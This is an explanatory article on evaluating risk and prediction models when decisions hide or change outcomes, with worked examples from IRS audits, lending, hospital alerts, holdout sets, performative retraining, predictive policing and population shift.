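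The IRS started again in 2001. Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure* reports that the first sample contained about 46,000 returns, with a disproportionate number from people with high incomes. Without the weights described above, those returns would have too much influence on the results.

GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the auditors who work for the US Congress, describes a newer method that uses machine learning to choose the sample. The sample had already shrunk by then, as GAO found, from 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 to 4,000 for 2018, because the IRS had fewer resources. The IRS dropped its traditional random sampling after tax year 2019. For 2021 it drew two samples:

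- 1,500 returns, for which the IRS grouped returns by how much they might reveal about new kinds of error, then chose at random within each group, so that every return had a chance;
- 2,500 returns that the models predicted were likely to yield a large change in tax.

Only the first of these can show what the models miss across the whole population. The second resembles the fraud office's flagged claims. It may improve knowledge of errors by people with high incomes, but small samples give much less detail on other groups. The programme used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500. Other things being equal, this more than doubles the margin of error for that group.

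A random audit can also give the wrong answer, because auditors miss things. The IRS adjusts for this statistically, which raises its estimate of tax that individuals underreported from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Almost half of the higher estimate is therefore tax that no auditor found. GAO reports that IRS officials don't know whether the adjustment is too large or too small. In one pilot, two groups of IRS examiners reviewed the same returns from very rich taxpayers and generally identified different problems.

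The programme is still running in 2026, but in a weakened state. Johnson, who introduced the new research methods at the IRS, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that they remain in force, but that the latest published projections, for tax year 2022, still rely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. The next estimate was due in autumn 2025 but had not appeared by 19 September 2026, when *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Trump administration was holding it up. According to GAO, work on a process for validating the models that choose the sample was on hold in May 2025.

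The IRS has considered adding data from ordinary audits to make up for the small sample. That would bring back the selective labels problem, since the IRS chooses those returns because it expects to find errors. There are also likely to be fewer ordinary audits to add. *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (The Fiscal Times, 2026) links the fall in audit revenue in fiscal 2025 to the loss of staff. IRS officials interviewed for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that with fewer audits, the agency may not have enough data to train new models or retrain old ones when tax law changes.

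### Algorithms that choose which cases to try

A plain lottery is as likely to pick a case that is easy to predict as an uncertain one. Computer scientists have looked for more efficient ways to learn from cases that a model would reject. In *Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000), a learner accepts or rejects a series of items, and finds out whether an item was good only if it accepts it. A learner that wrongly rejects one kind of item may go on doing so forever, because nothing corrects it.

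A simple solution is to accept a small share p of the items that the learner would reject. Suppose there is a perfect rule, and that a learner with feedback on every item would make at most M mistakes before finding it. Over T items, the random acceptances add at most about pT mistakes. Each wrong belief that leads to rejections lasts until a random acceptance exposes it, which takes about 1/p wrong rejections on average. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most about

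pT + M/p.

This limit is smallest when p = √(M/T), where it equals 2√(MT). If M is 4 and T is 10,000, the learner should accept 2% of the items it would otherwise reject, and can expect at most about 400 mistakes, compared with four under full feedback. Over a million items, p falls to 0.2% and the limit rises to 4,000, a much smaller share of the total. Loans are harder because no rule predicts default perfectly and the best rule can change, so a lender can't safely let its rate of random acceptances fall to zero.

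Other algorithms favor the kinds of cases they have the least data on. One common method, called an upper confidence bound, ranks each case by its estimated chance of success plus a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose a company has interviewed 1,000 candidates from familiar universities and hired 20% of them, but has interviewed only 20 from unfamiliar universities and hired three (15%). With a bonus of two standard errors, the familiar group scores 22.5% and the unfamiliar group 31%, so the next interview goes to someone from an unfamiliar university. The bonus shrinks as the company interviews more people from that group. If the group's hiring rate stays at 15%, its score falls below 22.5% by its hundredth interview.

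Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) tested this approach in *Hiring as Exploration*, using a large company's records of job applicants. Their algorithm chose whom to interview and gave extra weight to candidates unlike those in earlier data. They estimated that a larger share of its picks would be hired than of the recruiters' picks, and its picks were also more diverse. A conventional model trained on past interviews also improved the hiring rate, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. These were simulations on past records, so the researchers had to estimate the results for applicants the company had never interviewed.

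Such algorithms usually learn to make good decisions with smaller losses than a lottery, but their data is worse for measuring accuracy. An upper confidence bound algorithm selects cases by a fixed rule, so many cases have no chance of selection, and weighting the selected cases can't correct for their absence. The averages can also be biased, because the algorithm stops choosing from groups whose early results are bad. Suppose half of the people in a group would default. A lender lends to one person in the group, stops if that person defaults, and otherwise lends to one more. Half the time it records a default rate of 100%, a quarter of the time 50% and a quarter of the time 0%. The recorded rate averages 62.5%, although the true rate is 50%.

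An institution can avoid much of this by choosing cases partly at random. It can use the algorithm to set each case's probability of selection, keep every probability above some minimum, and record the probabilities to use as weights. The first of the two IRS samples works similarly, since it favours unfamiliar kinds of return but still chooses at random within each group.

### Who bears the risk

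People chosen for random audits bear a burden so that the tax system can improve for everyone else. The Taxpayer Advocate Service calls them "guinea pigs" and recommends paying those whose audits lead to no change in their tax. It also suggests considering whether to waive any extra tax and penalties unless the audit uncovers fraud. A waiver would be fairer, and it might improve the data by making people more open with auditors. In 1995, a House committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for such taxpayers, but Congress didn't adopt it.

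The 16 borrowers who defaulted may have been better off without a loan, because they now have debts and damaged credit records. A lottery that includes people whose predicted risk of default is 70% may also conflict with the European Union's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which allows a lender to grant credit only when its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay.

The objection is much stronger when a wrong acceptance endangers people who never agreed to take part. A court could learn how accurate its model was by releasing some high-risk defendants at random, but some of them might hurt someone. In US federal courts, a judge who finds that no release conditions would reasonably protect the public must order detention, so those defendants can't be released at random. A child-welfare agency that ignored some alarming reports at random would face the same objection. Investigating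 a random sample of the reports it would otherwise dismiss is easier to defend, though an investigation can distress an innocent family.

In the pilot experiment, there were 20 accidents in training planes. Four were fatal, and all four trainees involved had scored below 7. Men with scores that low had 15 of the 20 accidents, but they also made up 83% of the group, and many of them left before flying much. There were too few accidents to show how much danger the experiment added.

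In medicine, the test itself can cause harm. A biopsy can cause bleeding or infection, and it can find a cancer that would never have made the patient ill. In the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, researchers offered biopsies to men at the end of the study, whatever their earlier test results. Among 2,950 men whose PSA blood test had never been above the usual threshold, 15% had prostate cancer. A study limited to men with high PSA levels could not have found this, but many of these cancers were probably harmless, and a man who learns of one may have treatment he doesn't need. Doctors therefore need informed consent before testing unflagged patients at random, and patients who agree may differ from those who refuse. Where possible, a scan or several years of follow-up is a safer substitute, though it may miss some cases.

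Another partial remedy is to sample only near the threshold, where a wrong decision is likely to do the least damage. Karlan and Zinman (2010) describe an experiment of this kind in *Expanding Credit Access*. A South African lender randomly chose some applicants it had narrowly rejected and asked its loan officers to reconsider them. The loan officers made the final decision and refused many of them again. The loans benefited the borrowers on average, despite an annual interest rate of about 200%, and there was some evidence that they were profitable for the lender. Such results are useful to a lender considering a slightly lower threshold, but they don't show how applicants far below it would behave.

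The lender with 400 refused applicants would face the same limitation. Suppose 150 of them have scores just above its threshold, and it lends to 40 of those, chosen at random, and ten default. The estimated default rate for the 150 is 25%, or about 38 defaulters. Any number of the other 250 could be defaulters, so even if that estimate is exactly right, the model's sensitivity could be anywhere from 38% to 83%. If the lender assumes that applicants with higher scores default at least as often as those near the threshold, the lower limit rises to about 63%.

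## Measuring accuracy when the decision changes the outcome

Random acceptance lets an institution observe outcomes it would otherwise never see. Even when a hospital sees every patient's outcome, treatment can change those outcomes before anyone records them.

### How a successful alert makes its model look wrong

Suppose a model scores 1,000 hospital patients and flags 200 of them as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 100 of the flagged patients would deteriorate, and so would 20 of the other 800. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 60 of the 100 deteriorations among flagged patients.

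| | If nobody acted on the alerts | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 200 flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Events among the 800 unflagged | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 67% |
| Specificity | 89% | 83% |
| Negative predictive value | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the outcome, stays the same because the alerts changed nothing for them. Every other measure gets worse, although the model is as good as it was. (The AUC here treats the model as having only two scores, flagged and unflagged.) If treatment had prevented all 100 events among flagged patients, the positive predictive value and sensitivity would be zero. The AUC would be 0.40, worse than guessing, because every remaining event would be in a patient with a low score.

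The hospital can't tell from the recorded outcomes which kind of model it has. Forty events among 200 flagged patients could mean that a good model prompted effective treatment, or that these patients only ever had a 20% risk and the treatment did nothing.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how treating flagged patients would change the measured accuracy of a published hospital model. When the model flagged an untreated patient in past records, they counted the patient as treated with some probability. If a patient counted as treated had deteriorated, they deleted that event with some probability. As both probabilities approached 1, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. A hospital that judged the model by such an AUC might abandon it even though it was saving lives.

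### Estimating what would have happened without the model

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that assumes the model affects care only through its alerts, so unflagged patients have the same outcomes as they would have had without the model. If the hospital also knew how many events would have occurred in total without the model, it could subtract the events among unflagged patients to find how many flagged patients would have had. In the example, this gives 120 − 20 = 100.

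A hospital using the model can't observe the 120 events that would have occurred without it. It could take that number from the year before it introduced the model, but only if nothing else had changed since. Suppose this year's patients are healthier and would have had only 90 events without the model. The true positive predictive value would be 35% (70 of 200), but using last year's event rate would still give 50% (100 of 200).

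Ansari and colleagues therefore estimate the model's causal effect on the event rate, written CE(M). This is the rate with the model minus the rate there would have been without it, which in the example is 6% − 12%, or −6 percentage points. If D is the event and A is an alert, the corrected measures are:

- positive predictive value = P(D | A) − CE(M) / P(A)
- sensitivity = 1 − P(D | no A) × P(no A) / (P(D) − CE(M))
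- specificity = (P(no A) − P(D | no A) × P(no A)) / (1 − P(D) + CE(M))

For the 1,000 patients, the corrected positive predictive value is 0.20 + 0.06/0.20, or 50%. The sensitivity is 1 − 0.02/0.12, or 83%, and the specificity is 0.78/0.88, or 89%. These are the values in the first column of the table. The negative predictive value needs no correction.

To estimate CE(M), the researchers consider whether doctors would treat each patient with the model and without it. The model makes no difference to patients whom doctors would treat in both cases or in neither. It gives the effect of treatment to patients whom doctors treat only because of the model, and takes that effect away from those who miss out because of it. Nobody can observe which patients are which, but the terms that depend on this cancel out, leaving

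CE(M) = E₁ × P₁ − E₀ × P₀,

where P₁ and P₀ are the shares of patients treated after and before the model's introduction, and E₁ and E₀ are the average effects of treatment on those patients' risk. If doctors never used the treatment before, and now give it to 150 of the 1,000 patients and lower their risk by 40 percentage points on average, CE(M) is −40 × 0.15, or −6 points.

The researchers tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated doctors, and varied how strongly the doctors responded to alerts. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was about 40% below its true value, and the uncorrected positive predictive value was about 65% below. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values, even when another new test also prompted doctors to treat more patients.

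This test was easier than a real one because the simulated doctors used only information that the model also had. Real doctors often treat patients because they look ill. If the records don't show how ill patients looked, the treated patients will have been sicker than the untreated ones they are compared with, and the treatment will seem less effective than it is. If the hospital estimates that treatment lowers risk by 30 percentage points instead of the true 40, for example, the corrected positive predictive value will be 42.5% instead of 50%.

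The size of this error depends on the number of extra treatments per alert, here 150 for 200 alerts. If an intensive care unit is always full, a model can change which patients get a bed but not how many. The error then nearly disappears, as long as the estimated effect of treatment is wrong by the same amount before and after the model is introduced.

Doctors may also take the absence of an alert as reassurance. If they stop treating some unflagged patients and ten more of those patients deteriorate, the negative predictive value falls to 96.25%, and the method's starting assumption is false. The method works only for yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, so it doesn't cover a model that updates its score every hour.

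Adding treatment to the model as another input is simpler, but it can make the predictions worse. Doctors gave the treatment to the sickest patients in the past, so a model trained on those records may associate treatment with higher risk. It will then predict a higher risk for a patient who is treated, even though the treatment lowers the actual risk.

### Withholding alerts at random

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by scoring every patient but withholding the alerts for some, chosen at random. Suppose it does this for 200 of the 1,000 patients. About 40 of them will score high enough for an alert, and about 20 of those 40 will deteriorate. The estimated positive predictive value is 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 65%. Among flagged patients whose doctors did receive the alert, 20% deteriorate, so the alerts prevent about 30 events for every 100 flagged patients.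 Withholding the alerts for the 40 flagged patients therefore results in about 12 events that the alerts would have prevented.

Doctors probably had reasons to think the flagged patients they chose not to treat were safe, so those patients can't substitute for a random sample. Even when the hospital hides the scores of randomly chosen patients, doctors who see many other scores may learn to guess the hidden ones. The hospital can reduce this problem by randomly choosing doctors instead of patients, so that some doctors see no scores at all.

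Ansari and colleagues object that once alerts are part of normal care, withholding them may endanger patients. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, argue that using scores for everyone can do more harm than withholding them from some patients. Their example is a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. If researchers later retrain the score on these women's outcomes, it will underestimate the risk for similar women, who may then go without aspirin. A random group of women whose doctors don't see the score (a "holdout set") provides outcomes without this distortion. The women in this group lose the benefit of the score, but without their outcomes the new score would be less accurate for everyone.

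The holdout set must be large enough to train a good score and small enough that few patients miss out. Suppose there are N patients and n of them are in the holdout set. Let k₁ be the expected harm per patient without a score, and k₂(n) the expected harm with a score trained on n patients. The total harm is

k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n).

For example, suppose 12% of patients have the event when doctors don't use a score, and a score trained on a holdout set of n patients reduces this to 6% plus 600/n percentage points. With 10,000 patients, the best holdout set has 1,000 people, and the expected number of events is 714. The expected number rises to 906 with a holdout set of 200, because the score is poor, and also with one of 5,000, because half of the patients don't benefit from a score. With a million patients, the best size is 10,000, or 1% of them.

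Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that treatment records can replace a holdout set, because it is hard to tell how much a score influenced a decision. The causal correction doesn't require knowing this for each patient. Its weakest point is that it needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect. A hospital could check that estimate with a small holdout set, then use the correction for routine measurement.

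### When harm makes the model look right

Acting on a prediction can also make the model look better while it hurts patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example. A cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all patients near the end of life, and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because their prognosis is poor. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

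Here is a version with invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do badly. Stopping their treatment causes twenty more deaths within six months, which makes the prediction more accurate and raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

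They also worked out when a change in AUC indicates harm. Their analysis assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that the model divides patients into two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes. The AUC rises if the gap between the two groups' outcomes widens, and falls if it narrows.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
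|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. Only patients with a poor prognosis lost their treatment, so a wider gap means they did worse. In the second row, patients with a good prognosis gain a treatment, and a wider gap means it helped them. In the third row, low-risk patients lose a treatment, and the gap widens if they are better off without it. The hospital alerts belong in the bottom row because high-risk patients gained a treatment that helped them, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

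Few hospitals meet the assumptions exactly, because doctors usually treat some patients and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging a model that a hospital has already adopted without a proper trial.

Checking calibration would have revealed the change in the radiotherapy example. If the model correctly predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours under the old policy, it now overestimates their survival by 20 percentage points. In the hospital example, a predicted risk of 50% for flagged patients would be 30 points too high. Both models are now miscalibrated, even though the radiotherapy policy caused deaths and the hospital policy prevented deterioration.

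Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated on past patients and still well calibrated once doctors use it, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment makes no difference. Either way, the model has not improved treatment decisions. This result depends on the same assumptions as the table. With more than two groups, a model could stay calibrated even though its use helped some patients and harmed others with the same score.

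To find out whether a model helps patients, some researchers recommend a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to it and compares patients' outcomes. The bail trial in Dane County was similar. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. In another trial, caseworkers mostly ignored recommendations about which job programme would suit each unemployed person. Such a trial can show that a tool made no difference without showing whether its predictions were right.

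### Retraining on outcomes that the model has changed

An institution that notices a drop in accuracy may retrain its model on recent outcomes. Suppose the hospital does this every year and gives alerts for scores above 30%. In the first year, the flagged group has a score of 50%, doctors treat these patients, and 20% deteriorate. The retrained model gives similar patients a score of 20%, so they get no alert and no treatment, and 50% deteriorate. The next model flags similar patients again. The hospital will alternate between the two models as long as it keeps retraining, and each model will be wrong about the year it is used.

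Retraining is more likely to settle if people respond gradually to the score. In an example from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. Suppose doctors increase treatment in proportion to the score and reach full treatment at 60%. A first score of 50% leads to an actual risk of 17%. The next model predicts 17%, so doctors treat less and the risk rises to 39%. The next two rounds of retraining lead to risks of 24% and 34%, and the risk approaches 30%, where the prediction matches the outcome and retraining changes nothing.

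Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, named this condition performative stability in 2020. A model is performatively stable if no other available model would fit the outcomes better while the stable one is in use. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the population and outcomes that result from using it, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its prediction error, or loss, on a case Z. A stable model θ* satisfies

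θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ*).

They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the population and outcomes can move when the model's settings change by one unit, γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the settings change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the treatment example with squared error as the loss, γ equals β, so ε must be below 1 to guarantee that this distance shrinks. There ε is two-thirds, because each extra percentage point of score lowers the actual risk by two-thirds of a point. With an alert threshold, a tiny change in score can move the risk by 30 points, so no finite ε can limit the change.

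The theorem assumes that the institution finds the best-fitting model each time from unlimited data. With finite samples, retraining can get close to the stable model, but noise keeps shifting the result. If any of the three requirements fails, retraining may never settle on a model, as Kehrenberg and colleagues also stress.

A score can be stable while patients do badly. In the treatment example, doctors who see the stable score of 30% give half the full treatment, and the patient's risk is 30% when it could be 10%.

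A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest prediction error, either. Suppose a customer's risk of default is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The stable prediction is 75%, which makes the risk 75%. A prediction of 83% would raise the risk to about 77% but have a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188). The exaggerated prediction has a lower error because it pushes the outcome closer to certainty, which makes it easier to predict. This example, adapted from a coin-tossing one in the 2020 paper, shows why a lender shouldn't judge its model by prediction error alone.

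When people respond only weakly to predictions, the stable model is close to the one with the lowest error, but when they respond more strongly, it can be the worst available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which the only stable model has the highest possible error on the population it creates. This can happen when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Repeated retraining is certain to converge in that range, so an institution that keeps retraining could end up with the worst model.

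### Retraining only on accepted cases

The convergence theorem assumes that the institution sees everyone's outcome, but a lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. Valdrighi and colleagues proved in 2026 that retraining on those applicants alone can end arbitrarily far from the right model.

The proof uses a population of applicants who would all repay. The feature x is −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the rest. The lender's model has a single setting θ, which ranges from 0 to some maximum B. The model converts θx into a probability of repayment, which is 50% when θx = 0, and the lender accepts anyone whose probability is at least 50%.

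If the lender could see all outcomes, it would choose θ = 0, give everyone a repayment probability of 50% and accept them all. Any higher value would improve the predictions for the 10% but worsen them for the 90%. But suppose it starts with θ slightly above 0. It accepts only applicants with x = 1, and all of them repay. The value of θ that best fits these loans is the highest one allowed, B. If B is 5, the new model gives a repayment probability of 99.3% to the applicants it accepts and 0.7% to the others. The lender keeps refusing nine out of ten applicants, all of whom would repay, and its loan records will never reveal the error because they include only the applicants it accepts.

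B can be as large as we like, so the distance from the right model has no limit. The example is artificial, because no allowed setting can represent the fact that everyone repays. But the failure occurs after a single round of retraining, and missing outcomes are enough to cause it, since the applicants don't react to the model.

The researchers' remedy is to include refused applicants and prepare for the worst. The lender sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each refused applicant's probability of repaying. The expected loss for that applicant changes in a straight line as the probability changes, so it is greatest at one of the two limits. The method replaces the unknown loss with a smooth formula that is always at least as large as this maximum:

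ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)),

where ℓ₀ is the loss if the applicant defaults and Δ is the loss if the applicant repays minus ℓ₀. Accepted applicants keep their ordinary loss. The lender then retrains as usual on the total.

Limits of 0 and 100% on a refused applicant's chance of repaying are always valid, but narrower limits work better. Valdrighi and colleagues narrow them by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. If 60% of accepted applicants with certain features repay, and the chance of repaying can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference in the features, then a refused applicant one unit away has a chance between 45% and 75%.

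Retraining this way may not converge, but the model eventually stays within a fixed distance of the stable model that retraining with full outcomes would produce. That distance shrinks as the lender refuses fewer applicants or narrows the limits. In a simulation of 400 rounds with 100,000 applicants each, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. Retraining on accepted applicants alone ended further from the stable model. A method that combined reweighting with imputation did much worse, probably because a strict threshold leaves no accepted applicants to represent the refused ones.

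In the main experiments, the method used the correct figure for how quickly repayment changes between similar applicants. A lender can't learn that figure from accepted applicants, since repayment might change more sharply among those it refuses. The researchers also tried estimating it from a small group of applicants accepted at random, so a lender may still need to accept some applicants this way to use the method safely.

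### Police patrols and recorded crime

Police face a similar problem if they use crime records to decide where to patrol, because patrols create new records. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software, to drug crime in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in some poor, largely non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent most patrols to places that already had many records. When the researchers assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever they patrolled, and added these crimes to the algorithm's data, its predictions for those places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

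Critics objected that PredPol didn't predict drug crime and used crime reports instead of arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data did include reports without an arrest. More importantly, even data that represented all crime fairly at the start would become unrepresentative once the algorithm directed the patrols.

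*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this with an urn of coloured balls. A red ball stands for a crime recorded in area A, and a black ball for one in area B. Each day, an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

Suppose a patrol finds crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. A fair division would send 52.4% of patrols to B, but in the long run B gets all of them. The number of balls for each area grows in proportion to how many are already there, so B's slightly faster growth eventually gives it almost all the balls in the urn. If both areas have the same crime rate, the final division depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, and the officer never learns that the areas are alike.

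Residents' crime reports help a great deal in this model because they come in no matter where the officer is. If reports reflect the true crime rates and count as much as crimes that officers find, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B about 53.6% of patrols, close to the fair share. Real reports may help less, since some communities report fewer crimes than others. The researchers also simulated PredPol's algorithm and found that it remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

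The paper's solution is to discard some of the crimes that officers find, and a larger share where patrols are frequent. Suppose an officer spends 900 days in area A and 100 in area B, and finds a crime on 10% of days in each. The records show 90 crimes in A and ten in B. If the police keep each crime in A with 10% probability and each crime in B with 90% probability, about nine will remain from each area. This has the same effect as weighting randomly accepted loans by their chance of selection. In the simulations, the patrols then moved towards the correct division.

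Simpler methods can have the same problem. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used Baltimore's crime records to compare PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes were most concentrated. They simulated 300 days of patrols under eight sets of conditions, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. PredPol led officers to the largest average share of crimes in seven of the eight. But patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight when they followed PredPol, and in six when they followed the last month's hot spots.

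The direction of the racial bias depended on the data. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the algorithm used records of aggravated assault, but in most cases towards White neighbourhoods when it used records of all crimes. This evidence is limited because Semsar and colleagues had to treat recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened.

Neither the Oakland nor the Baltimore simulation allowed for patrols that deter crime. If patrols do deter crime, a heavily patrolled area could look safer than it would be without them, as with treated patients, and the algorithm might send officers elsewhere. Real records reflect both deterrence and the extra crimes that patrols find, and the total number of recorded crimes isn't enough to separate the two effects. A randomised trial in Los Angeles, which Semsar and colleagues discuss, compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas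 with days when human analysts did. It found no significant racial difference in arrests, but it didn't examine how patrols would shift after the algorithm had been used for a long time.

Feedback can occur even when nobody retrains the model, because a decision about a person can become an input to that person's next score. In *Beyond Validity*, Laufer (2021) studied 12,066 court cases from Philadelphia. Among defendants with similar risk factors, those who received longer sentences spent more time in prison for later cases. Studies that check criminal risk scores usually count new arrests over one or two years. In Laufer's simulations, a bias too small for such a study to detect grew over repeated decisions into a clear difference between groups.

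## How changes in the population make a risk model less accurate

Using a model can change the cases it scores, but most changes in a population have other causes. Patients get older, surgeons get better, courts start sending reminders by text message, and hospitals buy models built in another country. Depending on what has changed, a model can lose calibration, discrimination or both.

### Four kinds of change

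Let X be the recorded features of a case and Y its outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of features and outcome. There are two ways to split it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y).

P(X) is the mix of cases, P(Y) is the base rate, P(Y | X) is the risk for a case with given features, and P(X | Y) is the mix of features among cases with the outcome and among cases without it. Statisticians classify population shifts by which of these change and which stay the same. The diabetes clinic and stroke centre examples below come from van Amsterdam (2024), *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*.

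- Mix of cases: P(X) moves and P(Y | X) stays fixed. A diabetes clinic sees far more people with diabetes than a family doctor does, but a 60-year-old with diabetes has the same risk of a heart attack in either place.
- Base rate: P(Y) moves and P(X | Y) stays fixed. More of the patients at a stroke centre have had a stroke, but a stroke looks the same on a brain scan there as in any other hospital.
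- Relation between features and outcome: P(Y | X) itself moves. If heart surgery becomes safer, a patient has a lower risk of dying than someone with an identical record had ten years earlier.
- Recording: the cases stay the same, but the data about them changes. A laboratory's results may start to arrive after the model has run, for example.

When the mix of cases changes, the overall share of patients with the outcome usually changes too. The risk for a patient with given features stays the same, whereas a pure base-rate shift changes it.

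Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients. It flags 320 of them, giving each a risk of 50%, and gives the other 680 a risk of about 6%. Both figures are correct at first, so 160 flagged patients and 40 unflagged ones have the outcome. The table shows what each kind of change could do. In the last row, a missing test result makes a quarter of the patients who should be flagged look healthy, so the model doesn't flag them.

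| Change | Flagged | Observed risk, flagged | Observed risk, unflagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 50% | 6% | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Mix: fewer high-risk patients | 150 | 50% | 6% | 60% | 91% | 0.76 |
| Base rate: 5% instead of 20% | 230 | 17% | 1% | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Relation: a treatment halves the risk of high-risk patients | 320 | 25% | 6% | 67% | 73% | 0.70 |
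| Recording: missing test results | 240 | 50% | 11% | 60% | 85% | 0.73 |

The change in mix harms only discrimination, and the change in base rate harms only calibration. The other two harm both in this example.

Van Amsterdam proves that the results for mix and base rate hold in general. Sensitivity depends only on cases with the outcome and specificity only on cases without it, so changing the ratio between the two groups does not affect either measure or the AUC. Calibration depends only on the risk given the features. If a model gives the right probability for every combination of features, it will still do so if some combinations become more common, as long as the new population has no combinations that were absent from the old one. A model that is right only on average may become miscalibrated when the mix changes. For example, if it overestimates risk for the young and underestimates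 it for the old, the errors may cancel out in one town but not in another with more pensioners.

The kind of shift to expect depends on whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes the predictors. Age and cholesterol help to cause heart attacks, so a model that uses them to predict future heart attacks should keep its calibration when it moves to a clinic with different patients. A disease causes its symptoms, so a model that diagnoses the disease from symptoms should instead keep its discrimination.

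Van Amsterdam tested part of this on 1,170 later evaluations of 342 published heart disease models. The variance of the change in AUC from the original study was about eight times as large for models that predict the future as for diagnostic models. But only 16 of the evaluations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no usable figures on calibration. Systematic reviews have also found that the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic models vary with how common the disease is. One likely reason is that hospitals with many cases also see more advanced ones, which are easier to detect.

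The theory implies that if a model's calibration and discrimination are both the same at two hospitals, the hospitals probably have similar patients, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well the model would work elsewhere. Van Amsterdam considers it better evidence of robustness if one measure changes and the other stays the same.

### When the outcome becomes rarer

The base-rate row of the table deserves a closer look because the model appears unchanged by the usual measure. If b is the base rate, then

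positive predictive value = sensitivity × b / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)).

When a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 80% and the base rate is 20%, the share of its alarms that are correct is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%. If the base rate falls to 5% and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, that share drops to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or 17%, and doctors go from seeing one false alarm for every true one to seeing almost five.

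If only the base rate has changed, the old scores can be corrected. Every patient's odds of the outcome change by the same factor, which is the population's new odds divided by its old odds. When the base rate falls from 20% to 5%, that factor is (5/95) / (20/80), or 0.21. A score of 50% has odds of 1, which become 0.21, a probability of 17%. A score of 6% becomes about 1%.

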